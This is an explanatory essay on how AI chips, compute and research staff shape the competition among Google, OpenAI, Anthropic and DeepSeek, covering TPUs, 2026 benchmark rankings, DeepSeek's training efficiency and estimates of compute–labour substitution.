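Google has had both a frontier laboratory and its own AI chips for longer than any other company. It began using its tensor processing units (TPUs) in 2015, two years before OpenAI considered merging with the chipmaker Cerebras. In 2017, Google probably had far more hardware than any other AI laboratory, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models. OpenAI still overtook Google, using transformers and Nvidia chips, which suggests that owning both chips and models does not by itself decide who leads.

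### Designing the chip and the model together

Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. In an ordinary processor, much of the time and electricity goes into moving those numbers to and from memory. A TPU has a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip can use each number many times without fetching it from memory again. The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers, arranged 256 by 256. It could only run finished models, but the second generation, in 2017, could also train them.

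Google's engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need about twice as much computing power. In a 2017 paper, they reported that the first TPU ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its time, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. These figures come from Google's tests of its own chip, and the advantage is probably much smaller now because Nvidia has since added circuits for the same kind of arithmetic.

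Chip and model teams in one company can adapt to each other's work. Google's researchers found that networks learn well with imprecise numbers, so TPUs use a 16-bit format that keeps the range of a 32-bit number but drops most of its digits. This halves the memory each number needs. The model teams choose layer sizes that suit the chip. Several TPU generations use a grid of multipliers that is 128 wide. A layer with 1,024 columns fills the grid exactly eight times, while one with 1,030 needs a ninth pass that leaves most of it idle.

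A chip team can also ask researchers at the same company what they plan to train next, but the researchers may not know. Google announced its second TPU a month before its researchers published the transformer, so the chip's designers are very unlikely to have planned for it.

Google also saves money by using TPUs because it avoids paying Nvidia's profit, which is more than half of Nvidia's revenue. It still pays the chip company Broadcom for design work and TSMC for manufacturing. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that Broadcom earns a lower margin on custom AI chips than on some of its other products because of the demand for memory. Broadcom buys that memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. A company with its own chip design is therefore better protected against Nvidia's prices than against a shortage of memory or factory space.

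### How the transformer reached OpenAI

In June 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need". Most earlier networks for language read one word at a time and carried a summary forward, so they couldn't start on the 500th word until they had finished the 499th. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and mixes in information from them in proportion. It can do this for all the words of a training passage at once, which suits any chip that does thousands of multiplications in parallel.

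The transformer could be trained on any such chip, including Nvidia's. The researchers trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia graphics processors. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors at the time, so it could try the idea without anything like Google's hardware. It kept the half of the design that generates text and trained it to predict the next word. Its first GPT (the T stands for transformer), released in 2018, took a month to train on eight processors. OpenAI then made larger versions.

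In January 2018, Karpathy worried that OpenAI's publications were helping Google for free, but OpenAI also benefited from Google's research, and that June it released a model that relied on a Google publication.

OpenAI needed a lot of hardware for the later versions of GPT. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and built it a computer with 10,000 graphics processors. Google already had both the idea and the machines, but OpenAI could still build GPT-3 because the idea was in a public paper and Microsoft supplied the machines.

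### Why Google's early lead didn't last

In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics processors. That was 167 times as many as OpenAI had. He was guessing about a competitor, but even if his number was ten times too high, Google Brain still had about 17 times as many.

The emails OpenAI published also contain hints about how Google divided its machines. Sutskever wrote that DeepMind, Google's other laboratory, allocated 50 processors to each researcher in one area and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He had also heard that big jobs at Google Brain used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. David Luan, who worked on large models at both OpenAI and Google, said in 2024 that Google Brain's researchers got credits to spend on chips, and that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about 20 colleagues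 not to run their own.

If Sutskever was right that progress comes mostly from big experiments, the total number of chips matters less than how many a company will put on one job. Google did run some very large experiments. In 2017 it used about a hundred times the usual amount of compute to find a better design for an image classifier. But it was slower than OpenAI to put a large number of chips on one language model. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3 appeared. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPUs.

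Google was also slow to turn its research into a product. It announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but let only its staff and limited groups of testers use it. Google had more to lose than OpenAI, because a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation and one that worked well could take traffic from its search engine. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following April, Google merged its two laboratories into Google DeepMind, which suggests that its managers thought the old organisation had contributed to the delay.

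OpenAI could catch up because Google published the transformer, but that can't explain how OpenAI got ahead, since Google's researchers had the idea first. Google's split between two laboratories and its reluctance to put most of its chips on one model better explain OpenAI's lead. Google's caution about products explains why OpenAI got the users, and with them the income to rent more hardware. It's hard to say how much each factor mattered, since a single laboratory might have been just as cautious. But Google had enough chips to do what OpenAI did before OpenAI did it.

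### Where Google stood in late 2026

Google had plenty of hardware in 2026 too, but Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using only about a third of the company's AI chips at the end of 2025. Google also needs chips for its search engine, advertising, YouTube and cloud customers. So although Google owned the most AI hardware, DeepMind may have had slightly less to use than OpenAI rented.

For more than seven months of 2026, Google released no proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class, and it shelved one planned model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. It then released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model scored 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points higher than Google's last model above the Flash class.

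The tie lasted less than a month. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. Argon scored 50, behind GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Models can do better on public tests because the questions may have been in their training data, which might explain Argon's fall. But the new index also covers different tasks, so the reason isn't clear.

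Google took first place the next day, when Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but held it only briefly. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) then put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of 62. Google came third with 61 when it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

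Google does better in some other rankings. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, its models held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 seventh and no OpenAI model in the top ten. But only 26 points separated first place from tenth, and voters may prefer a more pleasant answer even when it comes from a less capable model. In October, Argon also led the Vals Index, which weights tasks by their sectors' share of the US economy. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports that Argon scored 68.9%, against 67% for Opus 5.5 and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

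Cheap chips could let Google compete on price even when its models are less efficient. On the September index, Google's Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000, but Argon cost less per task ($1.99 against $3.26) because Google charged less per token. That price included a 50% launch discount, and without it a task cost $3.98. The price also doesn't show what Google spends to run the model, and the company may have accepted a loss to win back customers. By mid-November, OpenAI's models offered most of the best combinations of score and cost, although OpenAI rented nearly all its hardware.

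### Renting TPUs to competitors

Google also shares its hardware advantage by selling other AI companies access to its chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. OpenAI had said that summer that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale.

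About a year after the TPU deal, Anthropic had the highest score on the Intelligence Index. The company also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and it hasn't said how much of Fable 5.2's training ran on TPUs. But good chips can't give Google a decisive advantage over a company that can rent them.

Google has reasons to supply TPUs to other companies. It earns rent and can spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips, and it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it profits if Anthropic does well. Nvidia has much the same reasons to supply its chips, but Google also has a leading laboratory that needs them, and renting TPUs to Anthropic leaves fewer for Google DeepMind.

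If Google's managers came to believe that AGI was close and that being first was worth more than the rent from Google's chips, they could stop offering new contracts. Anthropic would then have to find a lot of chips elsewhere during a shortage. Google's hardware therefore gives it more influence over which companies can keep competing than its place in the rankings suggests.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

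Anthropic and OpenAI don't want to depend on suppliers like this forever. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom to run finished models and plans to keep for its own use. OpenAI's stated development time of nine months covers only the design work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the team's first hires to sending the design to the factory, which they still consider extremely fast.

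OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to its laboratories to test its Jalapeño chip. On several open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test, which is unusual for a company's first attempt. They credit OpenAI's close matching of hardware and software. OpenAI measured up to 1.9 times as much work per watt in its own tests, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026). If these results hold up in normal use, Google's decade of experience gave it less of a head start in inference chips than one might expect. The results don't cover training, which Jalapeño isn't meant for.

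OpenAI also used its own models to improve the design, and estimates that their suggestions cut the circuit area of Jalapeño's two main calculating units by 13% and 10%. It has since used newer models to improve AMD's next graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. These are OpenAI's figures, but AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it has sent for manufacturing. AMD also sells to OpenAI's competitors, so those companies may benefit too.

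OpenAI's Jalapeno chip is still a small part of its hardware. HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* reports that the two companies plan to install 10 gigawatts of custom chips and networking by the end of 2029. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* described talks about a site for roughly 300 megawatts, about 3% of that plan. Reuters couldn't confirm the talks, and OpenAI was also discussing other sites.

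### Anthropic's chip team

Anthropic is much further behind on chips. In July it was talking to Samsung about manufacturing one but hadn't committed to a design (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*). The next month it confirmed it was hiring a design team. NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* reports that it gave no timeline and would keep using technology from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

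DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir*, an unconfirmed report, says Broadcom is working on Anthropic's design and that the first batch would be a test of around 200,000 chips, which it calls a small number for a custom AI chip. At 1,300 watts each, the chips would draw about 260 megawatts.

### Chips, models and rank

By November 2026 the ranking of the three leaders was the reverse of what ownership of chips would predict:

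| Company | Best Intelligence Index score found | Its own AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | Hiring a design team |
| OpenAI | 62 | First chip, for inference only, now being installed |
| Google | 61 | In use since 2015, for training since 2017 |
| Meta | 50 (late October) | Several generations |

The first three are close enough that a new model could change their order, so their ranking is not evidence that owning chips does harm. But Meta's position is harder to explain if having both chips and models is decisive. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI chips, and neither had a model in the top six when the new index began. A company can evidently have both and still lag behind, probably because of how it organises its research or what it chooses to train.

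The case against the view that a laboratory needs a lot of hardware, whoever owns it, is much weaker. Each of the three leaders was probably using the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI could copy the transformer with eight graphics processors, but it passed Google only after Microsoft supplied it with thousands.

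## DeepSeek: a laboratory with fewer chips

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, has tried to keep up with the leading laboratories using less hardware. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so DeepSeek has worked unusually hard to get more out of each one. It also publishes its models' parameters and many of its methods, so any competitor can use them.

### The $5.6 million training run

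In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that its own tests placed about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The main run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took only 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

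2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also covers only chip rental, not salaries. V3 learned to reason partly from the answers of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, which DeepSeek had to train first, and the 5,000 hours of tuning can hardly include that model's training.

At other companies, final training runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute spending, according to Denain and Wu. If V3's run took a similar share at DeepSeek, the computing for the whole project, including experiments, cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, though on many more projects.

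### Two ways to save arithmetic

V3 is a mixture of experts, so it needs only some of its parameters for each token: 37 billion out of 671 billion, or about 5.5%. To do this, DeepSeek split the largest part of most layers into many small networks called experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the choice of experts, which works like this:

1. A router gives each of 256 experts a score for how well it suits the token.
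2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process the token, along with a shared part that processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

A router can develop favourites. A few experts then do most of the work while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training target, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a correction, b, which the router adds to its score, s:

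choose the eight experts with the highest s + b

After each training step, the program lowers b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their results get.

The experts are on different chips, so the data for each token has to move between chips, and the H800's slower connections make this take longer. DeepSeek wrote software that does other calculations while the data is moving, and reported that this hid nearly all of the delay.

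DeepSeek's other big saving came from using less precise numbers. Laboratories mostly trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit ones. These take half the memory, and a chip built for them can do about twice as many multiplications a second. Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, though, so the computer has to round a lot. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, and a tiny adjustment to a parameter can disappear. DeepSeek therefore kept more bits for the steps that need them. It claimed to be the first to show that training this way works for an extremely large model.

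Other researchers had worked on both ideas before DeepSeek combined them effectively. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can benefit from them too, so they help DeepSeek catch up only until its competitors use them just as well.

### DeepSeek in 2026

In DeepSeek's V4 models, better software more than made up for a smaller model, but using the same methods in a larger model brought further gains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the older V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, with two new models. V4-Flash has only 284 billion parameters but beat V3.2 on many benchmarks. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, beat both on nearly all of them. On a test of understanding long documents, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5.

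In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. The company also cut the fast memory the model needs to store information about earlier text to a quarter of the previous amount. It said the new model beat V4-Pro, which it began to phase out. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that in early outside tests the model was cheaper for a given performance but had no clear lead in ability.

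The low prices attracted more work than DeepSeek's chips could handle. In October its servers were unreachable for about five hours, which some experts blamed on a lack of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that in November DeepSeek limited free users to concentrate its computing on paying customers. DeepSeek had taken its first outside investment in June and raised a total of about 150 billion yuan by October, which is roughly $22 billion, or 4,000 times the stated cost of V3's training. The largest share is reportedly for a gigawatt-scale data centre.

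Many of these chips will probably come from Huawei. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which DeepSeek gets computing it can't otherwise buy and Huawei gets a frontier laboratory to prove that its chips work. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). According to Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, the system already handles heavy traffic and also supports Nvidia's chips (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

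Training is harder. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with it. That month the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend chips to refine DeepSeek's largest model after its main training run (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But the main run usually takes most of the computing, and for V3 it took 96% of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek reportedly plans to do the main run for its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 (*Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend*, 2026). If that works, DeepSeek will depend less on US export rules and more on how many chips Huawei can make.

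### How fast software improves

V3 gives a simple estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, its main run took:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than six times as many as DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI released GPT-4 21 months before V3 came out. If V3 was at least as good as GPT-4, the compute needed to reach that level fell by almost a factor of three each year.

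But comparing another pair of models gives an absurd result. In May 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic had released its model three months earlier and used an estimated eight times as much training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 4,000-fold in a year. The comparison mixes progress over time with differences between the two companies, and three months is too short to extrapolate to a year.

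Researchers use more models than this, but their results still vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the estimates by Ho and colleagues and by Scher in the table below. The last column assumes that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that efficiency improves at a steady rate:

years to catch up = log(10) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | What it covers | Time to catch up with a tenth of the compute |
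|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly main training runs | 15 months |
| Scher, 2025, median | 16× | 2–200× around his overall guess of 20× | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| Scher, 2025, weighted mean | 57× | As above | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from what each researcher measured. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked only at how fast followers catch up. He chose a benchmark score and found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly gain. Followers have advantages that the first company lacked, such as a stronger model to learn from, so Scher's numbers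 should be higher than an estimate of how quickly better methods advance the frontier.

Scher's results also depend on which score level he chose. One level gave a gain of 2.1 times a year, and another gave nearly 30,000 times. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were causing the high average. When Scher removed them, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable. Many companies also don't publish how much compute they used, so a more efficient model may have reached some of these levels first without appearing in the data.

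Ho and colleagues' statistical model from 2024 falsely assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate. Epoch AI's essay estimates a gain of about ten times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The essay questions even that figure, because it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't very different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Some of it may have appeared only because companies kept adding compute, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses.

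### Compute or private methods

A follower's prospects also depend on how much of a leader's advantage comes from methods it keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, converted it to log-odds, and fitted this equation:

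score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

The release period represents improvements that everyone shares, the developer effect represents a company's private methods, and the remainder includes whatever is specific to one model.

Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but private methods mattered more for smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, which is surprisingly little for a company known for efficiency. Microsoft's figure may be too high, because its Phi models learned from synthetic data and the estimate doesn't count the compute that went into the models that generated it. Efficiency also varied within companies. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model near the top of the range got 41 times as much from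 its compute as one near the bottom.

Mertens and colleagues concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, but their frontier result may overstate the role of chips. They found that the training compute of the best models rose about 5,000-fold, starting from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data. OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4 by then. Rough outside estimates suggest that compute rose only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods improved 7.5-fold over the same period, nearly as much. They also calculated compute from the size of each model and its training text, so they would miss most of the extra training behind newer models that reason before they answer.

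### How methods spread

The easiest way to learn a rival's methods is to read about them. V3's report explains how its router works and how DeepSeek keeps its cluster busy, much as Google's paper explained the transformer. Staff who change companies, such as David Luan, who worked at both OpenAI and Google, can also take unpublished knowledge with them. A new employer benefits from their knowledge of which experiments failed, even if they never reveal a specific secret.

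A company that publishes a model's parameters gives its competitors the finished product as well. *Assembly of Experts* describes new models, called Chimeras, that its researchers made by combining the parameters of models DeepSeek had released. Such merging works for language models that share a design and a common ancestor, though one commenter on the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate had thought it worked only for a type of image generator. Merging models from two unrelated laboratories is much harder.

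In distillation, the follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, discards those that fail a check, and trains its own model to produce the rest. This requires neither a paper nor the stronger model's parameters. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. DeepSeek distilled one of its own models when it used R1's answers to train V3. Epoch AI thinks distillation may also help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, but cautions that Chinese companies don't catch up by distillation alone.

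A leader can hide its model's reasoning and block suspicious customers, but the remaining customers still see the model's answers. Its main protection is that distillation works best up to the teacher's level. To go further, a follower has to find new methods or use more compute, as the leader did.

### How far behind, and for how long

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months and 7 points. The lag was once much longer. Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with an open model. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but didn't quite match it, according to *Is the gap between open and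 closed models growing?*.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Measuring the gap in months can also make a large difference in ability look small. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that this matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. But by June, Anthropic's best model had scored 60.

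Cybersecurity tests show a similar lag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on a 32-step network attack. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

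DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did much worse on the long attack, where it fell below a model from seven months earlier that wasn't the best even then. However, a long run cost an estimated $1.19, against about $85 for the Anthropic models. So DeepSeek's efficiency helped it more on price than on the hardest tasks.

AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the best open-weight model yet but still far behind the leading US models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

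The lead changes quickly even among companies with plenty of chips. By Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's best model on 18 November 2025. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later, lost it to Google after 70 days and took it back after another 14, on 5 March 2026. The differences were smaller than the margins of error, so some of these changes may not be real, but neither company was far ahead.

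All of these comparisons use published models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. If a leader waits four months to release a model and its follower doesn't wait at all, a measured lag of four months is really eight. Those extra months would matter more if the unreleased model were speeding up the leader's research. DeepSeek, too, had a model in the R1 series good enough to help train V3 before it released R1 in January 2025.

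## Four laboratories' records: can researchers replace computing power?

DeepSeek's engineers wrote better software to make up for some of the chips they couldn't buy. Whether a laboratory can keep doing this by adding researchers but no hardware depends on how easily researchers can replace chips, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. This will matter more once AI systems can do research, because a company can copy such a system in minutes but needs years to build a data centre.

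### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often use this formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. The number a sets the weight on compute, and r sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

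Suppose a is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. The laboratory then adds researchers but no chips. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches a ceiling:

highest possible Y = 0.5^(1/r)

The ceiling is 4 if r is −0.5 and 32 if r is −0.2. If r is zero, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling. There is also no ceiling if r is positive.

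| r | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

Ten times the labour makes progress roughly two to four times as fast in every row, so a laboratory might not notice a ceiling until it had far more researchers than it has now. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so if r is negative and researchers are abundant, a company with twice as many chips as its rival improves its software about twice as fast.

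Researchers at Epoch AI once borrowed an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories, which makes r about −0.4 and the ceiling less than 6. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses their argument and gives −1.2 to −0.15 as the range of economists' estimates of r, for ceilings between about 2 and 100. But factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories.

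### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the laboratories' own behaviour. A company that wants to do a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible will use less of whichever input becomes more expensive. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily do the work of people, companies should have responded by buying a lot more computing per employee. If they can't, the mix should have changed much less. The equation is:

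ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the cost of an employee, p is the price of a unit of computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. If w/p doubles, compute per employee (K/H) quadruples when σ is 2 but rises by only 41% when σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They followed DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, and chip rental prices and training compute from Epoch AI. They took total staff costs from financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest. They gave each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

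This baseline gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute and researchers are therefore good substitutes, and a 10% rise in the relative cost of researchers is associated with about 28% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then changed what they counted. A laboratory that trains huge models may need huge experiments too, since a method that works in a tiny model can fail in a big one. So they replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

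E = x·K/T

T is the compute used to train the models. The factor x allows for smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

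### Why the answer reverses

The same purchases can support both conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the price of computing halves, the size of a frontier training run grows tenfold, and wages stay the same. A laboratory keeps the same staff and buys ten times as much research compute. Measured in raw compute, this is a very strong response to a modest fall in price, so the elasticity looks high (about 3.3).

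A full-sized experiment now needs ten times as much computing at half the price per unit, so it costs five times as much as before. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments, with the same number of people. If researchers could replace large experiments, it should have hired more people and run fewer experiments, so the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing looks like zero.

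The result has large consequences for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu describe progress in algorithms with this equation:

growth in A = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a productivity constant, and F is the production function from before. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes new progress easier, and λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel get in one another's way. If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research had found possible. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of compute limits F, and progress explodes only if φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

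### How much the data can bear

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different parts of the data and a different method of calculating compute prices. The table gives each elasticity with its standard error in brackets.

| Data | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
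| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimates don't all support the same conclusion. With the other compute prices, the estimated elasticity is 0.89. The true value could easily be 1, but if it is 0.89, researchers and compute are mild complements rather than good substitutes, and the ceiling in the worked example is about 325. The data from 2020 onwards, which are probably the most relevant because they include the large language models, can't rule out a value below 1 either.

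The frontier-experiments results are steadier, possibly because of a rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. If K is always a third of T, then K/T and the number of frontier experiments never change, so all the movement in experiments per employee comes from headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

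The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which leaves far more than a quarter for experiments. One critic calculated that, by Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The constant would absorb the error if it were the same proportion every year, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it was.

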